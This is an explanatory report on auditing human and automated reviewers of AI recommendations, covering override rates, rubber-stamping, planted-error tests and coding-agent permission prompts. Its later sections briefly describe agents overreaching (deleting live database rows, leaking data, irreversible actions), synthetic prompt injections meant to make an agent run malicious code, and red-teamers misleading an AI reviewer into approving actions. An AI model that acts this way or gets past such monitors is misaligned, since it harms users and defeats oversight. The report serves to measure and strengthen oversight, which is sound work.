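*Z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so *Z*(50%) is 0 and *Z*(97.5%) is about 1.96. Sensitivity measures how well someone tells dangerous commands from safe ones, and is unrelated to the disagreement rate *d* despite the similar symbol. The threshold reflects how much evidence of danger the person needs before refusing, relative to a neutral midpoint between the two kinds of command. A stricter reviewer has a lower threshold.

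Two more developers help separate skill from strictness. One has the same sensitivity as the first developer but refuses more readily, catching 99 percent of dangerous commands. The other refuses about 1 percent of prompts at random.

| Developer | Dangerous commands refused (of 5) | Safe commands refused (of 995) | Approval rate | Sensitivity (*d′*) | Threshold (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 4.5 | 5 | 99.1% | 3.86 | 0.65 |
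| Equally skilled, stricter | 4.95 | 63 | 93.2% | 3.86 | −0.40 |
| Unskilled | 0.7 | 30 | 96.9% | 0.78 | 1.49 |
| Random | 0.05 | 9 | 99.1% | 0 | 2.35 |

The counts are long-run averages, so some are fractions. The skilled developer and the random one have the same approval rate, even though the skilled one catches nearly every dangerous command and the random one almost none. The first two developers are equally skilled, but their approval rates differ by six points. In 2,000 prompts, the stricter one catches roughly one more dangerous command and makes more than 100 additional wrong refusals. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the dangerous command could destroy, which the approval rate doesn't measure.

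An auditor can't calculate *H* or *F* from an ordinary log, because it doesn't record which commands were dangerous. The auditor has to label a sample afterward or plant known errors among the normal prompts.

Thresholds can also move when the software changes. Benk and Miller had 290 people judge whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some worked alone, some received a recommendation from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time, and some could explore the AI's evidence without seeing a recommendation. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. But people who saw recommendations needed less evidence before saying a theme was present, while those who explored the evidence kept roughly the same threshold as people who worked alone. Knowing more about this kind of puzzle improved sensitivity but didn't prevent the shift.

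Judging word puzzles is very different from approving file deletions, and each person judged only 20 puzzles. Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern in a task closer to a permission prompt. With AI assistance, raters' accuracy on detailed unsafe plans for an agent fell from 89.7 percent to 81.2 or 84.9 percent, depending on the method, while their accuracy on safe plans rose. They had become more likely to call a plan safe. Combined accuracy could have hidden this change, and accuracy on unsafe plans matters more for a safety check.

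### Measures of appropriate reliance

Laboratory researchers have developed measures of whether people follow AI advice when they should. Most begin with the problem that agreement proves little, because a person who agrees with the AI may have reached the same answer alone. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people to decide first, then show them the advice and let them change their minds. They leave out every case in which the first answer already matched the advice, and calculate two rates from the rest:

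- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer, out of those where the person was at first wrong and the AI was right.
- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of cases in which the person kept their own answer, out of those where the person was at first right and the AI was wrong.

Two officials at the benefits office show why both rates are needed. Each reads the same 1,000 claims and at first disagrees with the tool on 140 of them. The tool is right on 95 of these and the official on 45. In the end, each official overrides the tool 45 times.

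| | Official A | Official B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides in the log | 45 | 45 |
| Overrides that were right | 30 | 5 |
| Overrides that were wrong | 15 | 40 |
| Relative AI reliance | 84% | 58% |
| Relative self-reliance | 67% | 11% |
| Final accuracy | 96.5% | 91.5% |

Officials A and B both override the tool 4.5 percent of the time, but A improves on the tool, while B would get better results by approving everything without reading it. The log contains 955 approvals for each official but doesn't show which 95 were changes of mind.

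In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The researchers selected the reviews so that half of the AI's advice was wrong. Without explanations, people who started with the wrong answer switched 30 percent of the time when the AI was right, and people who started with the correct answer switched 28 percent of the time when it was wrong. The similar rates suggest that people were mostly reluctant to change their minds. This fits the results better than Schemmer and colleagues' view that people could recognize bad advice, which they based on people keeping their correct answer 72 percent of the time. When the AI highlighted the words behind its judgment, people switched 39 percent of the time when the advice was right and 31 percent when it was wrong, which suggests that they had begun to tell good advice from bad.

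*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines a person's reliance level as the probability that they choose the AI's answer when it differs from their own. It compares the person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and makes the best use of it, then divides the shortfall into two parts. Reliance loss is the part that comes from following the AI too often or not often enough, and discrimination loss is the remainder, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

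Officials A and B both followed the tool in 95 of their 140 disagreements, a reliance level of 68 percent. An ideal official would have the same level if the claim files contained enough information to settle every disagreement, so neither official has any reliance loss. Their mistakes are all discrimination loss, and telling Official B to "override more" or "trust the tool more" would not address this.

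Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern in data from an earlier experiment with questions from the US law school admission test. Participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, which the original researchers had suspected was the main problem, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from accepting the AI's answers on the wrong questions.

Both methods require two pieces of information: the reviewer's answer before seeing the AI's advice, and the correct answer. Most override logs contain neither. An organization can collect the reviewer's initial answer by hiding the recommendation until the reviewer has entered a provisional decision, perhaps for a random tenth of cases to limit the extra work. Establishing the correct answer requires independent adjudication or an outcome that settles the question.

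Laboratory percentages shouldn't serve as targets for a court or a hospital, because they come mostly from people with little experience of the task. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance, and 20 of them used novices. Twenty of the 22 also collected an initial human answer, so the two-step method is well established.

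### How many cases are enough

A reviewer with no overrides may simply have seen too few cases. If someone's true override rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, the "rule of three" upper limit on the true rate. After 100 cases without an override, the true rate could still be about 3 percent.

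The lower the expected override rate, the longer a run of approvals must be to cast doubt on it. Twenty claims without an override are enough for a rate of 14 percent, but a rate of 4.5 percent takes about 65. The skilled developer in the earlier table refuses fewer than 1 percent of prompts, so even 300 approvals in a row would not be surprising.

Catch rates are harder to pin down because dangerous cases are rare. A developer who answers 50 prompts a day, with five in every 1,000 dangerous, sees about five dangerous commands in 20 working days. Catching all five would still be compatible with missing 45 percent in the long run. (The rule of three gives 60 percent here, because the approximation is poor for samples this small.)

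A reviewer who handled 30 cases is much more likely to have an extreme override rate by luck than one who handled 3,000, so ranking reviewers by rate tends to put those with the fewest cases at the top and bottom. A funnel plot avoids this by showing each reviewer's rate against the number of cases they handled, with limits around the group average that narrow as the number of cases grows. A control chart uses similar limits to follow one rate over time.

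For a group that overrides 5 percent of cases on average, the approximate 95 percent limits are 0.7 to 9.3 percent for a reviewer with 100 cases and 3.6 to 6.4 percent for one with 1,000. A 2 percent override rate is therefore within the limits at 100 cases but below them at 1,000. In a group of 40 identical reviewers, about two would fall outside these limits by chance, so analysts often add wider limits, three standard errors from the average, before singling anyone out. At 1,000 cases, the wider limits are 2.9 to 7.1 percent, and a 2 percent rate is still below them. At 100 cases, the lower limit is zero, so even a reviewer who never overrides would not fall below it.

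If a manager needs one figure for each reviewer, a pooled estimate is safer than the raw rate. It combines the reviewer's record with the group average, giving more weight to the record as it gets longer. A simple version adds a fixed number of imaginary cases at the group average. With 100 added cases at 5 percent, a reviewer with no overrides in 20 real cases gets an estimate of 4.2 percent (5 out of 120). A reviewer with none in 1,000 gets 0.5 percent (5 out of 1,100). A statistician would choose the number of imaginary cases based on how much reviewers' true override rates differ, using fewer if the differences are large.

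Both methods assume that reviewers see similar cases and that the cases are independent. If one official handles all the disputed claims, a high override rate may reflect the cases rather than the official. A coding agent can ask 40 nearly identical questions during one task, and the auditor learns little more from 40 approvals in a row than from one. Counting each task once, or widening the limits to allow for this clustering, reduces the risk of accusing someone because of one unusual afternoon.

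Neither method can detect a problem that the whole group shares. If all 40 officials override 1 percent of recommendations, they will all sit near the middle of the funnel plot, and pooling will pull any outlier's estimated rate toward 1 percent. Only a baseline from outside the log, such as the 14 percent from blind review or the 4.5 percent of overrides worth making, would show that the whole office had stopped reading the claims.

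## Signs of rubber-stamping in the log

Signs of rubber-stamping include an override rate far below the baseline from blind review, decision times too short to read the case, approvals in batches, reviewers who all behave alike, and approvals that don't vary with the stakes or the AI's stated confidence. Each can also have an innocent explanation.

### A rate far below the expected one

An auditor computes this sign by dividing the override rate in the log by the rate of overrides worth making, using the same kinds of case and the same months for both. At the benefits office, 4.5 percent of recommendations are worth overriding, so an official who overrides 2 percent is making less than half the expected number of overrides. Over 1,000 claims, that is 20 overrides instead of 45, a gap too large to explain by chance. But the official may have had easier claims than those in the blind review,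 or the tool may have improved since that review.

Polish job centers had a much lower override rate. From 2014 to 2019, they used a scoring tool to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined the help each person could apply for. A counselor interviewed the person and entered the answers, the software calculated a category, and the counselor could change it. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that counselors changed only 0.58 percent of the categories. Later figures were higher but stayed below 4 percent.

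Trust in the tool is an unlikely explanation. In an official evaluation cited by GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019), 44 percent of job-center staff called the tool useless for their everyday work. The tool also left out facts that counselors thought important. Its list of 22 obstacles to taking a job didn't include homelessness or a criminal record.

Catalonia's prisons use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate risks such as reoffending, violence in prison and failing to return from temporary leave. Staff rate each inmate on 10 or 43 factors, a formula turns the ratings into a risk level, and about 100 "validators" confirm or change it. In AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, Catalan justice official Jordi Camps said the validators' level matched the algorithm's in at least 95 percent of cases. According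 to a more exact count from the newspaper La Vanguardia, cited in the magazine Telos, staff had contradicted the tool in 3.2 percent of 89,638 uses since 2009.

RisCanvi makes enough mistakes to leave room for more disagreement than that. Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit of the algorithm, found that the 43-factor version had rated 81 percent of the people who later reoffended as medium or low risk. Validators could not have known to correct most of those ratings. But Castillo Ocaranza, who has studied the tool, reports that it is about as accurate as human experts and tends to be more lenient than prison officials. If staff were judging independently, their own errors, the tool's errors and the difference in leniency should produce disagreement in more than one case in 30. The Eticas Foundation, which examines the social effects of algorithms, infers that staff mostly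 accept the score by default.

The validators' task may explain the low rate instead. AlgorithmWatch says they decide whether the risk level fits the ratings that other staff entered, and a level calculated correctly from those ratings will nearly always fit them. Camps also said that the score informs decisions about release but does not determine them. If officials refuse leave to an inmate with a low risk level, they have departed from the tool's assessment without changing the level, so the 3.2 percent may not include that case. An auditor would need to compare the risk levels with the decisions on leave and parole.

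### Claude Code's prompts and plans

According to Anthropic's figures from August 2026, Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Anthropic infers that many users click through the prompts reflexively, though it acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

The plan figure shows that Claude Code users are willing to say no, but not how many prompts they should refuse. The formula for unread approvals gives an unread share of 92 percent if a careful user would also refuse 39 percent of prompts, and 25 percent if a careful user would refuse only 4 percent.

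People also reject plans and permission prompts for different reasons. Someone may reject a plan because they want a different design, even if nothing in it is dangerous. A permission prompt usually concerns one small step in work the user has already requested. Users who ask for plans may also be more careful than average.

Anthropic's tests of its automatic classifier provide a rough baseline for judging how often users refuse prompts. Anthropic ran the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, which it treated as harmless. The first stage, tuned to err toward blocking, flagged 8.5 percent of them, and the full system blocked 0.4 percent. The users' 3 percent refusal rate falls between the two, so it isn't obviously too low. The comparison is loose because employees may work differently from customers, and users also refuse harmless commands they don't want.

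The trend is a little more suspicious. Anthropic reported a 93 percent approval rate in its earlier article on building auto mode, so refusals have fallen from 7 to 3 percent if it counted them the same way both times. Growing fatigue could explain the fall, and so could better models that propose fewer unwanted commands. Saved "don't ask again" rules are a poor explanation because they tend to raise the refusal rate.

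Records of harm fit Anthropic's inference better. The company examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, looking for severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database. Manual approval had failed to stop such harm in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions that used it. In auto mode, such harm appeared in 2.4 percent of flagged sessions, though people may have chosen different modes for different kinds of work.

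Anthropic is probably right that many users approve requests without careful review, but the 97 percent approval rate would be weak evidence by itself. The best support comes from an experiment in which paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands planted in their work.

### Decision times too short to read the case

Decision time runs from when the case appears on the screen to when the reviewer answers. An auditor compares it with a reading floor, the least time someone would need to read the necessary material. At about 240 words a minute, a 600-word claim takes two and a half minutes to read. The share of decisions below the floor is more useful than the average time, because a few long reviews can raise the average.

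The minimum review time has to fit the case, because a developer can read `npm test` in a second and an official may already know a claimant's file from last week. Long review times can also mislead, since a claim left open during lunch will look like a thorough review.

The Polish figures show why it matters which activity was timed. In 2015, 69 percent of the interviews lasted four minutes or less, which left at most 15 seconds for each of the 16 answers counselors had to fill in. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska suspect that counselors never asked some of the questions directly. But these times cover the interview, not the decision to accept the category, so they are better evidence that the software worked from poor data than that counselors accepted its results without thinking.

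### Approvals in batches

Many logs record when a reviewer decided but not when the case appeared. The auditor can still calculate the share of a reviewer's decisions that came within, say, five seconds of the previous one. A high share may mean that the reviewer approved a whole list at once, or that they read the files earlier and entered all the answers together.

The best-known example comes from the US health insurer Cigna. Its PxDx system checked whether Cigna covered the test or procedure on a claim for the patient's diagnosis, and company doctors signed off on denials when it didn't. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) reported from internal documents that the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor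 told the reporters that submitting 50 denials took ten seconds.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It described PxDx as a simple way to speed up payment for routine procedures, and denied that it used AI. It also said the review took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. Patients who sued the company in 2023 allege that its doctors never gave their claims the individual review that California law requires. In 2025, a federal judge allowed part of the case to proceed, without deciding whether the allegations are true.

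Nobody can read a medical record in 1.2 seconds, so the dispute is over whether the doctors needed to read one. If a policy never covers a certain test for a certain diagnosis, the record might not change the answer. In that case the doctor's signature adds nothing, and the log records the software's decision as a doctor's. It would be useful to check how often doctors removed a claim from a batch before submitting the rest, because that would show that someone had looked at individual claims.

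### No difference between reviewers

People who judge cases for themselves usually differ in strictness, so their override rates should vary by more than chance. Suppose 40 officials each decide 1,000 similar claims and together override 2 percent. If they all had the same underlying rate, their override counts would have a standard deviation of about 4.4, and about 95 percent of them would have between 11 and 29 overrides. If the actual standard deviation is also about 4.4, the log contains no evidence that the officials differ. If it is 10, some officials are much more willing to override than others.

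Uniform override rates can have a good cause, such as thorough training or a rule so clear that every competent official applies it the same way. To check, an auditor can have the same officials review cases without seeing the tool's advice. If their decisions differ widely then but hardly at all when they see the advice, they are probably deferring to it.

An average override rate can also hide two groups of reviewers. Polish job centers had an average of 234 unemployed people per counselor in 2014. If every counselor had handled 234 cases and had a 0.58 percent chance of changing the category in each, about 74 percent of counselors would have made at least one change. Only 49.3 percent did. This suggests that some counselors made repeated changes while others never made any, although uneven caseloads could explain part of the gap.

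HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018) describes a similar split among clerks. Many treated the computer as the definitive decision-maker, while others used its result as one part of a broader assessment. An auditor who looked only at the national rate would miss this difference.

### No response to stakes or confidence

A careful reviewer should look harder at a case when a mistake would do more damage or when the AI is less sure of its answer. To test for this, an auditor sorts the log into groups by stakes or confidence and compares the override rates and decision times. Suppose the benefits office's tool marks 800 of 1,000 claims as high-confidence and 200 as low-confidence. Two officials each override 20 of its recommendations:

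| | High-confidence claims (800) | Low-confidence claims (200) |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement in blind review | 8% | 38% |
| Official C's overrides | 16 (2%) | 4 (2%) |
| Official D's overrides | 4 (0.5%) | 16 (8%) |

Both officials override the tool on 2 percent of claims overall. Official D may still miss many errors, but concentrates overrides on the claims where errors are likely. Official C overrides at the same rate whether or not the tool is confident, as someone choosing claims at random would.

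Official C has a defense if the screen didn't show the confidence rating. C would also have one if the tool made as many mistakes when it was confident as when it wasn't, but the blind review rules this out, because disagreement is nearly five times as common among the low-confidence claims.

Comparing overrides by stakes requires similar care. An office may send its most serious cases to a specialist, leaving the ordinary reviewer with serious cases that are unusually clear. A reviewer who fears blame for releasing a dangerous prisoner might override only low risk ratings. Comparing overrides of low ratings with overrides of high ones would reveal this pattern, which an overall rate hides.

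For Claude Code, the equivalent test would compare how often users refuse harmless commands with how often they refuse commands that delete files or send data outside the company. If users refused 3 percent of both, that would be much stronger evidence for Anthropic's inference than the 97 percent approval rate is. If they refused 1 percent of the harmless commands and 60 percent of the dangerous ones, fairly attentive users could have produced the same overall rate.

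### Why attentive reviewers may rarely override

Polish counselors who changed the category the software assigned had to type a justification. The software warned them that it recorded every change, and the ministry could inspect the changes later. Accepting the category required no explanation. A counselor with hundreds of people on a caseload could disagree with a category and still decide that changing it wasn't worth the trouble.

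*When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that counselors were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to correct it openly, and that some worked around it. The scoring rules made these workarounds possible. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska) explains that the tool gave each answer between 0 and 8 points. Anyone with more than 59 points went into the third category, which excluded them from most employment programs.

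Suppose someone scores 57 points after giving help with finding work as the main reason for registering, which adds no points. If the counselor records health insurance as the reason instead, the score rises by 4 points and the person moves into the third category. The log then shows agreement, as with the loan officer who re-entered an applicant's income. Some counselors described doing something similar for homeless people, making sure they ended up in the third category whatever their automated score.

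Such workarounds show that a counselor was thinking, but not that the decision was fair. Unemployed people couldn't see which answers their counselor had ticked and couldn't formally appeal. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal criticized the lack of a legal procedure for requesting a different category. Without such requests, counselors were less likely to hear about mistakes that would have justified an override. The court ruled against the system in 2018, and the government stopped using it a year later.

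Managers can discourage overrides more directly. nH Predict, a tool from the UnitedHealth subsidiary naviHealth, estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or similar facility after leaving hospital. STAT's *UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm to cut off Medicare patients' rehab care* (Ross and Herman, 2023) reported that managers told staff to keep stays within 3 percent of the tool's prediction, and later within 1 percent, and that staff who missed the target risked discipline. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1 percent is less than five hours. Under such a target, a log would contain few overrides even if staff read every file.

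UnitedHealth says that nH Predict guides decisions about the care a patient may need but doesn't make coverage decisions, which depend on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. Families who sued the company in 2023 allege that the tool replaced doctors' judgment and has a 90 percent error rate. That figure is the share of appealed denials that were later reversed, and the families estimate that only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the error rate for all denials could be much lower. In 2025 a federal judge dismissed several of the claims but let the contract claims continue, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

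Fear of blame can have the same effect without a numerical target. Martínez Cristóbal argues that Spanish officials who use RisCanvi and VioGén, a police tool that assesses the risk of repeated domestic violence, set aside their own judgment partly because their institutions reward caution. If something goes wrong, an official who overrode the tool has to defend a personal decision instead of pointing to the tool. The argument is plausible, but RisCanvi's 3.2 percent figure isn't enough to distinguish this pressure from automation bias or the validators' narrow task.

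Reviewers may also lack the information or authority to disagree. Someone who sees only a score and a two-line summary has little basis for rejecting the recommendation, however carefully they read it. *How Context Matters*, which also studied the Polish tool, groups the influences on caseworkers' oversight into policy, organization, professionalism and technology. An auditor who blames every low override rate on inattentive staff would overlook most of these influences.

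To separate pressure from inattention, an office could stop requiring a written justification for overrides in a randomly chosen half of its cases for one month. If overrides rise sharply in that half, the paperwork had been suppressing them. The office would still need blind review to establish whether the additional overrides were right.

### Which combinations justify suspicion

Some signs measure the same behavior. Fifty approvals in ten seconds show up as both a batch and 50 short decision times, so an auditor shouldn't treat the two signs as independent evidence. A combination of signs is more persuasive when no single innocent explanation accounts for all of them.

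| Pattern in the log | Likeliest explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Few overrides, times below the reading floor, and no extra time or overrides for doubtful or serious cases | Rubber-stamping | Whether reviewers read the files somewhere else |
| Few overrides overall, but more time and more overrides for doubtful cases | Careful reviewers with a good tool | A blind review of the approvals |
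| Few overrides, adequate times, and frequent changes to the inputs | Reviewers who disagree but avoid overriding openly | The recommendation before each change |
| Adequate times but almost no overrides by anyone, even where blind review finds errors | Pressure, missing information or no authority, though deference to the tool is also possible | What the screen shows, and what happens to someone who overrides |

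The first pattern justifies an investigation. A good tool could explain the low override rate and easy cases could explain the short times, but neither explains why a reviewer would spend only three seconds on a serious case that the AI had marked as doubtful. The suspicion of rubber-stamping is stronger if the same reviewer disagrees with the tool much more often when its recommendation is hidden.

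Even this combination doesn't prove rubber-stamping, because the log doesn't show what the official would have done with a wrong recommendation. A careful official and one who reads nothing may both approve 300 correct recommendations. An auditor can tell them apart only by seeing how each handles the tool's errors, and if the tool is accurate, errors may be too rare to wait for.

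## Testing reviewers with planted errors

An ordinary log can't show a reviewer's catch rate, the share of errors the reviewer stops, because it doesn't distinguish missed errors from correct approvals. Rechecking old cases helps only if errors are common. If five in every 1,000 commands are dangerous, an auditor who rechecks 400 approved commands will find about two dangerous ones at most, which is too few to estimate the catch rate.

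Planting errors avoids this problem. The auditor slips a case with a known wrong answer into normal work and records whether the reviewer catches it. Reviewers who catch 120 of 200 such cases have a catch rate of 60 percent, at least for errors of that kind under those conditions.

### Designing the plant

The auditor should plant errors that the system could plausibly make, that would do real damage, and that everyone would agree are errors. Past incidents and successful appeals are good sources. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 34 people without software backgrounds approve or refuse 18 actions by a simulated personal assistant. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and participants refused these 59.6 percent of the time. Twenty-seven participants refused a public post announcing that the user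 was traveling, but only four refused a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight. The user hadn't asked for the call, but many travelers would welcome it, so the low figure may reflect what participants wanted more than how carefully they read. The auditor can have a few experts review the planted errors beforehand, with plenty of time, and drop any on which the experts disagree.

A planted error must never cause harm when a reviewer misses it. With a coding agent, the safest method is to change only the text on the screen, so that clicking yes runs the harmless command the agent actually proposed. A benefits office could invent a claimant and set its payment system to reject that case number. It shouldn't alter the recommendation on a real claim and rely on somebody to reverse the decision later. Catching a planted error can also do damage. A developer who spots an apparent data leak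 may shut down a server, so the software should reveal the test as soon as the reviewer answers. The auditor also needs to remove the planted errors from the override log before anyone calculates the ordinary rates.

Reviewers shouldn't know which cases are planted, and neither should a supervisor who might warn them. Reviewers can know that testing takes place, which is fairer to them if the results could affect their jobs. The planted cases should also appear at random, because if they always arrive on Monday morning, the results only show how well people review at that time.

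Someone who refuses everything will catch every planted error, so the auditor also has to score correct cases. In Yan's experiment, the same people refused about 6 percent of the actions that the user's task required. Together with the 59.6 percent, this gives a sensitivity (*d′*) of roughly 1.8, between those of the skilled and unskilled developers in the earlier table.

The last step is a confidence interval. Wilson's formula works for small samples and for rates near 0 or 100 percent. With *p* as the observed catch rate, *n* as the number of plants and *z* as 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, the limits are

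[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

| Plants | Caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 21–100% |
| 20 | 16 | 80% | 58–92% |
| 100 | 80 | 80% | 71–87% |
| 1,053 | 143 | 13.6% | 11.6–15.8% |

One plant for each of 1,000 people therefore gives a precise rate for the group and almost no information about any one of them.

### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

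The last row of the table comes from an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers refused it. Anthropic's automatic classifier, given the same commands, blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent.

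Anthropic also reported how often only one of the two caught a command, which is enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused 15 percent of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5 percent of those it let through. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently hard for people to catch too. Adding a typical tester as a second check after the classifier would have raised the catch rate from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

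Testers caught about 17 percent of the planted commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue could explain the drop, but so could differences between testers, because each saw only one planted command. Testers who click yes without reading may reach 50 prompts sooner than careful ones, in which case they would have received a disproportionate share of the later plants. Giving each tester several plants at random points would separate the two explanations.

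Research on airport security suggests that reviewers' detection rates probably do fall somewhat as they work. A 2018 newsletter from CASRA, a Swiss center for security research, describes screeners whose detection rate fell by 2 percent after ten minutes of heavy work, then dropped faster as the shift went on. The EU lets screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, although researchers know little about how performance changes over that time.

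The 13.6 percent catch rate may not apply to developers in general. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the figure when it announced that the classifier would replace most prompts by default. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted it, and they knew less than an owner would about which files mattered. A developer at work might be more careful for those reasons, or less careful after months of uneventful approvals. Anthropic didn't report how often the testers refused safe commands, so nobody can calculate their sensitivity.

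Even allowing for these limits, the testers caught too few dangerous commands for the permission prompt to work as a safety check. Developers who caught three times as many would still miss well over half.

The classifier's 89 percent is less reliable because it depends heavily on what the experimenters planted. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation from April 2026, used requests that left the scope or risk of a task unclear. Across 253 actions, it found that the classifier missed a significantly larger share than the 17 percent Anthropic had reported at the time, particularly because the classifier didn't monitor some file edits. Those ambiguous requests are a harder test than a "clearly dangerous" command, and Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. An organization has to plant borderline cases to learn how its reviewers handle them, even though the right answers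 are harder to settle.

### A reviewer that approves 99 percent and still catches errors

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs most commands in a sandbox, an environment that limits what they can access. It must ask for approval to act outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate AI agent that can answer these requests in place of the user. This agent approved 99.1 percent of the requests in a sample from OpenAI's own use of Codex.

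That number alone would look worse than the 97 percent approval rate of Claude Code's users. But OpenAI also tested the reviewer on synthetic cases in which an overeager agent transferred data it shouldn't have, weakened security or did something irreversible. The reviewer denied 90.3 percent of them. It also denied 99.3 percent of synthetic prompt injections, in which an attacker used hidden instructions to try to make the agent run malicious code, leak secrets or upload files.

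The two results are compatible because users had already approved the real requests, so few of them can have been dangerous. A good reviewer should approve nearly all of them. If every denial of a real request was a mistake, the reviewer had a false-alarm rate of 0.9 percent and a sensitivity of about 3.7 on the overeager cases. The hypothetical skilled developer in the earlier table had a sensitivity of 3.86.

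OpenAI and Anthropic used different test sets, so their figures don't show whose automated reviewer is better. Each company also designed or commissioned its own test, and synthetic errors may be more blatant than those agents make in real work. Trębacz and colleagues used synthetic errors because OpenAI's real traffic contains too few dangerous cases, which is the usual reason for planting errors. They also report that red-teamers, who look for weaknesses, sometimes misled the reviewer into approving commands it should have sent to the user.

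Even synthetic cases can have debatable answers. When Trębacz and colleagues added destructive deletions and data tampering to the prompt-injection test, the denial rate dropped to 90.2 percent. They explain that most of the cases the reviewer allowed were ones it judged not serious enough to stop. Researchers often agreed with the reviewer, so some of the apparent misses were errors in the answer key.

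### Rare errors are easier to miss

People miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts the experiment that established this, in which Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of searches that contained a target from 50 percent to 1 percent and the miss rate rose from 7 to 30 percent. One explanation is that people who seldom find anything stop searching sooner. Another, which *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* mentions, is that they get used to pressing the button for "nothing there" and sometimes press it before they have finished looking. A developer who has clicked yes 50 times in a row could easily do the same.

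Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that readers missed 30 percent of cancers in the clinical setting, where cancer is rare, and 12 percent of the same cancers in a set where it was common. Detection can drop much further when targets are extremely rare. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that players of a baggage-screening game found 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time.

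Rarity may help explain why Yan's participants caught so many more bad actions than Anthropic's testers. Seven of Yan's 18 prompts described bad actions, whereas the testers saw only one planted command in a session. Rarity can't be the only reason, because Yan's participants also read plain-language descriptions instead of shell commands and spent an average of eight seconds on each prompt.

Because of this effect, an auditor's catch rate depends on how often errors appear. If 3 percent of cases contain planted errors and one in 10,000 contains a real error, reviewers will probably catch a smaller share of the real errors than of the planted ones. Planting errors can also raise the catch rate, because it makes errors seem more common.

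Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested planted targets in a laboratory. Students looked for a letter T among shapes resembling an L, and 10 percent of the searches contained a T. Adding 50 planted Ts to 250 ordinary searches, each followed by a message pointing out the target, improved detection in the ordinary searches without a noticeable increase in false alarms. In a later experiment, students looked for both a T and an O, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often it was planted. A company that plants only file deletions may therefore make its developers better at spotting deletions but not data leaks.

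That could still be a worthwhile improvement, but planted errors haven't always helped. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce misses, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, though they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that readers detected cancer no better with inserted test cases than when two people read each scan.

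An auditor who mainly wants a measurement should plant few errors and delay feedback wherever that is safe. Pausing the planted errors may not immediately restore reviewers' normal behavior. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment in which airport screeners improved when banned objects became common and stayed better after the objects became rare again.

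### Fake weapons in airport X-rays

Airports have planted errors on a large scale for more than two decades. *One year later*, by Schwaninger and Wales, traces the idea to a 1964 remark by the psychologist Donald Broadbent about radar monitors and industrial inspectors. In 2000, Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* reported that the US aviation regulator was introducing threat image projection, which displays fictional weapons at random and records how screeners respond.

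The system adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately reveals whether the object was fake. If it was, the screener has to inspect the bag again without the added image, because it could also contain a real weapon. Airports typically do this with 1 to 4 percent of bags.

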